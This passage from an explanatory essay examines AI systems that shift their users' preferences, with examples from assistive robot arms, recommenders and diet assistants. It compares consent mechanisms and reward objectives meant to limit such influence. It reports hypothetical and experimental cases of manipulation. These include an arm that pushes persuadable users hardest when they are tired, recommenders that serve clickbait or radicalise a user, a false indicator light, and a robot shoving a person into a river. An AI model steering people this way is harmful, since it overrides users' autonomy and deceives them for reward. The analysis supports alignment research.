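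Both theories require comparing how strongly different selves feel, which Carroll and colleagues doubt we can do. Bykvist replies that we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that one person loves her partner more than another person loves his. Such comparisons may be enough for someone thinking through her own decision, but they are a weak basis for a company to decide on her behalf, especially if the company benefits from one answer.

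### Forms that consent could take

The easiest way to seek consent is to give a general warning. Most users of the adapting robot arm in the two-bottle experiment switched bottles despite a warning that it might not obey them. They could learn from such a warning that they might have to argue with the arm, but not that they might come to want something else. Ashton and Franklin suggest film classification as a model for more specific warnings. A classification describes what a film contains, so viewers can avoid films likely to upset them, though it doesn't predict how any particular viewer will react. The equivalent for a robot arm might be a notice that the arm resists some commands, and resists more if the user has given way before.

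Someone can give clearer consent by asking for a particular kind of change. A user who asks a robot to teach her how the arm drifts has agreed to have her beliefs about the arm corrected, but not to any change in where she likes to keep her medicines. This form of consent suits explicit influence best, because the designer knows what the system will try to change. It doesn't cover side effects that nobody has named.

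Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender ask the user's permission before showing her anything likely to change her preferences. The recommender would need to predict how each item would affect her, and those predictions could also help it plan such changes, much as Tian and colleagues' robot used its model of the user's learning. Designers would therefore have to keep the predictions used for asking permission away from the part of the system that chooses what to show. A robot arm couldn't stop to ask before every movement, so it would have to ask about kinds of change, perhaps before a session.

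Alice's original request was a binding instruction, meant to hold even if she later objected. Pettigrew discusses another of Derek Parfit's examples, in which a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he asks her to after losing his ideals. He later loses them and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because in an ethically important sense the man asking is no longer the man she made the promise to.

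Alice has an even stronger reason to bind her assistant than the nobleman had to bind his wife, because the assistant may be what changes her mind. His wife did nothing to make him less of a socialist. But an assistant that always refused to order fast food would hold Alice to a decision she might later have good reason to abandon. She could instead tell it not to try to talk her out of her diet. She would still be free to change her mind for other reasons, but the instruction would work only if someone could check whether the assistant had complied, which is difficult when the influence is unintended.

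The instruction would also be clearer if Alice said whether it depended on her continuing to care about her health. Bykvist observes that only some desires are conditional in this way. Someone may want to be married only as long as she still wants it, but want to be honest and healthy in future even if she has become dishonest and lazy by then. When Alice first makes the request, an assistant could ask her which kind of desire hers is.

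A more flexible approach is to ask people about their meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. A person might dislike mushrooms but wish that she enjoyed them, or love a film and wish that she didn't. Franklin and colleagues also describe preference-change preferences, which concern how a change comes about. A user might be happy to end up preferring the right tray if someone shows her that it works better, but not if the arm wears her down. Because people can state these preferences in general terms, they could cover changes that no designer foresaw.

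Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they admit that a recommender could target the meta-preferences first and then change the ordinary preferences with apparent permission. The assistant might have done this to Alice by first persuading her that caring about her diet was a kind of vanity.

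Meta-preferences can also be wrong to follow, as with the woman who wished she were more obedient. Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Carroll and colleagues' model also has a technical gap, because a person can score what the system does but can't directly score a change from one set of preferences to another. They suggest extending the model to allow this.

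Finally, a user could have the right to withdraw and to be told what has changed. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender show each user the preferences it has inferred and let her correct them. If it has inferred from her viewing that she loves musicals from the 1970s, she could say that this was a passing mood. The maker of a robot arm could store the robot's earliest estimates of what the user wanted and show them to her beside the latest ones.

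Such a report might help someone notice a change she would otherwise have missed. But a mistaken report could influence her, as the altered answers did in Hall, Johansson and Strandberg's experiment. Withdrawing consent stops only further influence, so if she has come to prefer the right tray, she may still prefer it after the arm is switched off.

### When the user depends on the robot

A person who needs a robot arm to eat can't easily refuse the maker's terms. If she can avoid the arm's influence only by giving it up, her agreement shows that she wants to eat, but it is little evidence of whether she accepts the influence. For her consent to be meaningful, the maker has to offer an arm that still feeds her if she refuses the influence. This might be a version that treats her goal as fixed and shows her what its sensors detect. It may be slower or make more mistakes, and she should know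 that, but she has no real choice if it becomes so poor that nobody could live with it.

*Robotic Nudges* (Borenstein and Arkin, 2015) discusses companion robots that deliberately nudge their users, steering their behaviour subtly without forcing it. A cash machine that returns the card before the money, for example, nudges people not to leave the card behind. Borenstein and Arkin focus mainly on robots that nudge people to treat others better, for instance by tapping a busy parent on the shoulder when a child has been alone in front of the television for hours. They don't decide whether this is acceptable, but they describe three ways to give users control over it, which also apply to robot arms.

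With an opt-in design, the robot nudges the user only in ways she has deliberately selected. With an opt-out design, it nudges her by default until she changes the setting. The third design, called "no way out", has no such setting, so she can avoid the nudges only by not buying or not using the robot.

An opt-out is appealing when a nudge, such as a reminder to take medicine, helps people who would never get round to choosing it. But people tend to keep whatever setting they start with, so their silence is poor evidence of consent. The problem is worse for someone with limited use of her hands. If she needs help to reach the settings menu, an opt-out may give her little more control than having none, and the carer she has to ask may like the arm as it is. A spoken command or a large switch that she can work herself would give her a more real choice.

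Borenstein and Arkin's examples of technology that users can't opt out of include speed limiters in some cars and phones whose owners can't stop the police from tracking their location. People defend these restrictions as protecting the public. That defence could apply to a robotic arm that won't swing a hot pan towards a visitor, but it does not apply to one that changes where its user keeps her belongings.

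The remaining argument is that the robot knows better than the user what is good for her. Borenstein and Arkin distinguish weak paternalism, which steers someone towards what she would presumably have chosen with more information or a clearer mind, from strong paternalism, which overrides her voluntary choice for her own protection. Motorcycle helmet laws are an example of strong paternalism.

Weak paternalism could justify pulling the arm away from a tray that the user doesn't know is full, at least when there is no time to tell her. If she knows the left tray is full and wants to make room in it because she likes her things there, pulling her to the right is strong paternalism and needs a much better reason than saving a few seconds. The robot may also be wrong, because a real arm's sensors can fail and its information about what the user cares about is incomplete.

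Borenstein and Arkin report wide agreement that nudging is generally acceptable for people with diminished mental capacity. Designers should not extend this view to everyone who needs an assistive arm, because being unable to lift a cup doesn't make someone less able to decide when to drink. A user who has trouble making some decisions may still be able to make others, so permission to guide her about medicines would not cover how she arranges her room.

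Only users can say how much control they want, and their answers may differ between tasks. Someone might gladly let a robotic feeding arm handle a full spoon by itself but want to choose each mouthful. People who have had little control over their daily lives may ask for little because their preferences have adapted to what they expected to get. That is no reason to dismiss what disabled people say they want, since everyone's preferences adapt to some extent. Designers can let people live with several levels of control before asking them to choose, then ask again some months later.

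AI systems should not treat giving in as consent. A user who is hungry or tired may go along with a robot arm because she needs the meal. If the robot interprets this as evidence that she is easy to persuade, as the arm in the two-bottle experiment would, it will push her most on the days when she is least able to refuse.

Borenstein and Arkin say that a robot's influence could be easier to reverse than that of some biomedical treatments, because people can switch a robot off. But someone who relies on a robotic arm at every meal needs to be able to switch off its influence and keep its help. It would also be sensible to discuss consent when the user isn't waiting to eat, with someone who has no stake in whether the user keeps the current settings.

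## Choosing an objective that limits influence without making the system useless

When a user switches off the robot tray arm's influence on her but keeps its help, the arm still needs an objective. Designers can't create one by deleting her goal from the arm's reward, because the reward never included her goal. Every replacement researchers have proposed gives up some useful help, so designers have to choose which kind to lose.

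### Telling the user the reason

The simplest remedy is to give the arm a light that shines on any full tray. The user can then change her mind because she sees that the tray is full, or ignore the light because she plans to make room. In the invented tray example, the robot loses 3 units of reward for three pushes. It loses none for using the light, because the light doesn't override anyone, so a robot that could predict the light's effect would already use it instead of pushing.

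The same reward would also favour a false light if that ended the disagreement sooner. Designers can prevent this by wiring the light straight to the sensor, so that the planner can't control it. Even then, a light is useless to someone who can't see it or has only a second to react. And if she knows the tray is full and wants it anyway, the disagreement remains, and the arm needs an objective that settles whether to obey her.

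Experiments with people provide only indirect evidence about this remedy. In the writing-assistant studies, people who read the assistant's arguments as a list changed their opinions less than people who wrote with it. This suggests that people can disagree more easily with a stated reason than with guidance during the task. Warning people about the assistant's slant made no difference, so telling the user that the arm may influence her is probably a poor substitute for telling her that the tray is full.

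A more direct test would repeat the two-bottle experiment with one bottle that really was heavier. One group would work with the arm that pushes, and another with an arm that told them which bottle was heavier and then followed their choice. The experimenters could also give both arms wrong information in some trials, to see which method makes mistakes easier to catch.

### Removing the gain from changing the user

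In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to stop a system from gaining anything through its effect on a person. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A user's preferences are their main example. Their objective scores each action as though the action had not changed the user's preferences, so nobody has to define which preferences are right.

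Let $Z_a$ be the preferences she would develop after the system takes action $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ those she would develop after a default action $\bar a$. An ordinary system and one with a path-specific objective maximise, respectively,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\mathcal{U}(a, Z_a)\,] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\,[\,\mathcal{U}(a, Z_{\bar a})\,] .$$

The objective still counts the action's other effects, but it removes the instrumental control incentive. In the terms of *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), the system would gain nothing from being able to choose its effect on the user's preferences separately from its other effects.

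Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the robot can barge them into a river. An ordinary robot does so. A robot with the path-specific objective scores the short path as though the person were still there, so it takes the long one. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path, since its objective doesn't reward helping them out.

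The robot can even gain reward from its own accidents. When Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes barged into the person by mistake and then used the short path. Its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43, though it would have been 0.9 with an 11-point penalty for each collision.

Applying the method to the tray arm produces the robot that plans as though the user's goal won't change. In the invented example, that robot let the task fail when it had plenty of time left, and changed the user's goal as a by-product when it had little. The method therefore makes some tasks fail and still doesn't rule out influence.

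Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions. There is less reason to expect stability in someone's habits with an arm she uses at every meal.

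They also tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of a news site, treating users' interests as delicate but their loyalty to the site as something the system could try to influence. The method slowed the drift in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. Interests still drifted because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Context swapping looked better at first but ended with more drift.

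Designers also have to decide what counts as delicate. If they include everything in the user's internal model, the tray arm gains nothing by shining a light on the full tray, because the light helps only by changing what she believes. If they include her preferences but not her beliefs, the arm can again raise its score by shining a false light. The calculation is also difficult. For effects that take more than one step, experiments generally can't show what the score would have been with her preferences held at their default, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

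### Using the no-action baseline

Another approach lets the system's effects run their course but changes who scores them. In their comparison of objectives, Carroll and colleagues call this natural shifts reward. It scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then under the no-action baseline:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\; R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] .$$

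Unlike initial reward, this objective allows for the ways a person's preferences would have changed anyway, instead of holding her to the ones she had on the first day. But the system can still gain from changing her if the person she would have become without its influence would like the results. Left alone, Derek would go on wanting to be a poet, so the best policy under this objective makes him an unhappy poet.

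The clickbait example shows a different failure, in which an objective that ignores how a system has changed someone also ignores the harm in that change. A reader who had seen only ordinary news would still trust headlines and would rate a misleading one highly. Judged by that reader's ratings, the best policy is to serve clickbait at every step, even though the real reader has stopped trusting the site.

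A designer can instead keep the usual reward and add a penalty. In their study of recommenders, Carroll and colleagues measure the shift a recommender causes by

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\, \hat r_t(u_t) - \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{safe}}) \,\big] .$$

Here $\hat r_t(u)$ is the value that preferences $u$ give to the item the user picked, $u_t$ are her actual preferences and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ are preferences the designer trusts. A change in taste adds no penalty if she would have enjoyed the same items just as much under the trusted preferences, but it adds a large one if she would have disliked them.

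Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender on the equally weighted sum of three scores, which rated its recommendations by the user's actual preferences, her initial preferences and the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations. Over a long horizon, adding the last two scores cut engagement by about 30 per cent, to 5.28. Those two scores rose from below zero to 6.21 and 4.57 respectively. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a company might not consider it so.

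The penalty worked almost as well when they trained the recommender entirely on their learned model of users. That version scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 on the same three measures when tested on the original simulated users. A company with a good enough user model could therefore train with the penalty before anyone uses the recommender. But all of these users were simulated, and a penalty based on wrong forecasts could discourage the wrong changes.

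Penalties also protect some people better than others. Take the simplified two-bottle calculation, in which the robot gains 1 point by getting its own bottle and loses 0.32 for each step of disagreement. Suppose designers charge it a further $p$ points whenever a user switches. Pushing someone with adaptability $a$ then pays when

$$11 - p - \frac{0.32}{a} > 10, \qquad \text{that is, when } a > \frac{0.32}{1-p} .$$

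A penalty of 0.5 doubles the threshold to 0.64, which protects moderately persuadable people but not the most persuadable. Protecting someone who always switches immediately requires a penalty of at least 0.68. Designers who set the penalty for an average user would leave the most persuadable people unprotected.

Forbidding departures from the baseline avoids having to set a price. The constrained objective that Carroll and colleagues examine maximises real-time reward, but only over policies that satisfy

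$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}) .$$

By definition, this requirement rules out all influence, and in most of the examples it rules out everything except inaction. A real robot arm could hardly satisfy it, because a person's cognitive state includes her beliefs, and anyone who watches the arm reach for a tray learns something about the arm.

### Deciding which selves have a say

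If designers are confident about which preferences are right, they can score every step by those alone. Carroll and colleagues call this privileged reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] .$$

The chosen preferences $\theta^*$ might be the user's own, corrected for known biases, or those of an idealised, better-informed version of her. The objective is sound if these preferences are well chosen, but we can't tell from the formula whether they are. Even when the choice is defensible, serving the chosen preferences can lead a person away from them, as serving Derek's ambition would.

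Carroll and colleagues propose a more democratic rule called ParetoUD. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect when $\theta$ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta .$$

Every version of the person that the system could bring about must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. The designer then picks a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version without being worse for another.

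Their example is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but they and the undecided Taylor all think staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to encourage either career. It doesn't require comparing the strength of the cook's enthusiasm with the teacher's, the kind of comparison between selves that makes real-time reward hard to defend. Pettigrew has suggested a similar test for nudges, which is that people should approve of them both before and after being nudged.

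Under the rule, the system would also choose the light over the push in the tray case, as long as some version of the user minded being pushed and none minded the light. But one version's objection is enough to rule out a policy, even if the policy would never produce that version. A system that could turn its user into a fanatic would have to satisfy the fanatic too. The rule therefore permits fewer policies as a system becomes able to change people in more ways.

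Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, because inaction always passes the test. This is a fair worry about real products, where some version of the user will usually disagree. In Taylor's case, however, the efficiency requirement rejects inaction because every version of Taylor prefers either career to inaction.

### Bob under all eight objectives

The Bob example makes the differences between these objectives easier to see. The calculation in an earlier section gave inaction a score of 0 by Bob's original preferences. Carroll and colleagues say that Bob's case has the same numbers as their personal trainer example, which gives:

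| Who is scoring | Showing conspiracy content | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Converted Bob | 100 | −100 |

These values change the earlier result only when there are two steps, where leaving Bob alone now wins instead of tying. With three steps, converting him still earns 100 in real-time reward, while leaving him alone earns 30. The next table gives the best policy for Bob under each objective and, for comparison, the best one for Derek. Both start with their original preferences.

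| Objective | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Converts him if there are at least three steps | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Converts him | Makes him a poet, then stops at the last step |
| Initial reward | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
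| Myopic reward (one-step horizon) | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged reward | Leaves him alone if original Bob is privileged, converts him if converted Bob is | Makes him a poet if ambitious Derek is privileged, leaves him alone if unhappy Derek is |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, initial reward and myopic reward would both keep showing him the content.

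Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid influencing either man without anyone having to decide which self is the right one. But they also fail to help Diana, the tired person in the trainer example. Her scores match Bob's, so under both objectives the system doesn't get her to exercise. Across their examples, Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight objectives either allows influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use.

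Carroll and colleagues also give a reason to think a cleverer formula wouldn't help. Any rule that uses only these numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike, so it can't make a system nudge Diana but leave Bob alone. They accept that their argument relies partly on the numbers leaving out things that matter, such as whether the system misled the person, but they doubt that designers could ever collect everything relevant.

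The examples show that each objective can fail, but not that failure is common. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which of a person's changing preferences should count. A designer can similarly look for an objective whose failures would be tolerable in a particular product.

### Adding constraints on how people change

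Kanwal and Tran try to supply some of the missing information. In Constructive Alignment, the system estimates what would be good for the person over time and works towards that, but only with policies that satisfy five proposed meta-preferences about how it is allowed to change her.

Inner coherence limits conflict between her immediate wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values. Reflective endorsement limits how much she would regret the outcome when looking back. Epistemic integrity says that her factual errors should not be expected to grow:

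$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})\,] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures the error in a belief $b$ that affects what she wants. Empowerment asks the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. Finally, bounded influence limits how far her expected preferences may be from a baseline:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} .$$

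The function $d$ measures the distance between two sets of preferences, and $\pi_0$ is the baseline policy. $B$ is a budget for the whole period, and $\delta_{\max}$ is a limit at each step.

The constraint on beliefs can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Conspiracy content would make Bob's beliefs less accurate, whereas a nudge to go for a run needn't mislead Diana. The constraint also solves the problem of the light, because the tray arm could gain by telling its user something true but not by telling her something false. Reflective endorsement doesn't protect Bob, because it relies on his judgement after he has been converted, when he approves of the change.

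Bounded influence needs more work. Kanwal and Tran intend the per-step limit to control the speed of change, but as written it only caps the distance from the baseline, so preferences could jump to the cap in one step. The budget is too strict because it adds up the distance at every step, so even a small lasting change eventually uses it up. With a budget of 5, a permanent shift of 0.1 becomes inadmissible after 50 steps, even if the user is glad of it. The formula also compares averages, so if designers apply it to a whole population, a recommender that moves half its users to the left and half to the right might appear to have moved nobody.

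Designers could fix each of these problems, for example by measuring distances separately for each user. They would still have to choose the limits, and Kanwal and Tran offer no experiments to guide that choice. The two also suggest that requirements should grow with a system's influence, which is easier to apply now. Under that rule, an arm that one person uses every day for years would need stricter checks than a ticket machine.

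### What doing nothing means after years of use

Most of these remedies compare the system with inaction, which is hard to define once a product is part of someone's life. Suppose a woman has used a robot arm to eat for three years. If inaction means taking the arm away, she can't eat, and every version of her would prefer almost any influence to that, so ParetoUD would permit a great deal of influence. If inaction means an arm that only follows her commands, the same rule becomes much stricter. The second baseline is fairer to her because she is choosing between kinds of arm, not whether to have one.

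Social media researchers have tried several baselines, including chronological posts, a different recommender, random posts and no platform at all. In their recommender study, Carroll and colleagues would ideally have compared users with people who could take in all the available content and choose freely. Since no such people exist, they used random recommendations. These were not neutral, because users who received random items in the simulation drifted the opposite way from users of the trained recommenders.

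A designer must also decide when the baseline starts. If it starts on the first day, the forecast of what the user would have wanted without the product becomes less reliable every year. Resetting the baseline to her current preferences at every step avoids this but brings back lock-in. Suppose Bob is already converted and the system replans at each step using the natural shifts reward. The system starts its baseline from Bob's converted preferences and uses them to score the first step, so it shows him the content. He stays converted, and the same thing happens at the next step. Carroll and colleagues confirm this result in their appendix.

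Kanwal and Tran let the baseline depend on the setting, so a teaching system might be measured against a human tutor instead of no tutor. This would help Diana, because a good human trainer would also have changed her. But someone has to decide how pushy a good trainer is. Kanwal and Tran also warn that a no-action baseline is a poor guide when a person is already on a harmful path, as with addiction.

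The manufacturer of an assistive arm could find people willing to use either the command-following version or another version, assign the versions at random, and compare the groups after some months. This would be better than comparing volunteers for the command-following version with everyone else, because the volunteers might differ from other users. The trial would measure what users would have wanted on average, which would otherwise be a guess, but it wouldn't reveal what any one person would have wanted.

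### The case for using influence

Many roboticists would object that this treats influence as a hazard when it is often the most valuable thing a robot provides. Tian and colleagues' teaching robot helped people give better commands. In Hong and colleagues' soup-making game, the best agents did better because of how they changed their partners' play. Chan and colleagues' simulated user did better with a robot that took her learning into account. Carroll and colleagues agree that influence can be a product's whole purpose, as with tutors and therapy chatbots.

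The two-bottle experiment comes closest to testing restraint on real users. Far fewer people switched bottles when the robot followed their choices. Under the researchers' reward values, this robot gave up 1 point out of 11 whenever it fetched the user's bottle. If the robot's bottle had really been better, a user might reasonably have wanted the extra point.

The argument depends mostly on that "if." Carroll and colleagues point out that research on beneficial influence mostly concerns tasks where everyone agrees what success is, such as making more soup or compensating correctly for a drifting arm. The roboticist has to assume that the robot's objective is right and its information is good. But the cautious designer also makes an assumption, that the person as she would have been without the system knows best. That person can be wrong too, for example when she is about to reach for a hot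 pan.

The invented tray example gives a rough idea of how sure the robot should be. Suppose its sensors may have confused the two trays. With probability $p$ they are right, and her tray is full. Otherwise her tray was fine and the other one is full. Pushing costs 3, plus 10 for a failed task if the sensors are wrong, while leaving her alone costs 10 if they are right. Pushing is better on average when

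$$3 + 10(1-p) < 10p, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > 0.65 .$$

A planner that treats its sensors as perfect never makes this calculation. Even one that does should prefer the light, which takes almost no effort and lets the user check the tray for herself.

One arm could follow different rules for different tasks. It could steer firmly away from a hot pan, where the danger is clear and there is no time to explain. It could teach its user about the drift if she asks. When arranging her medicines, it could show her what it detects and then follow her commands, because no sensor can determine that she is wrong about how she likes her things arranged.
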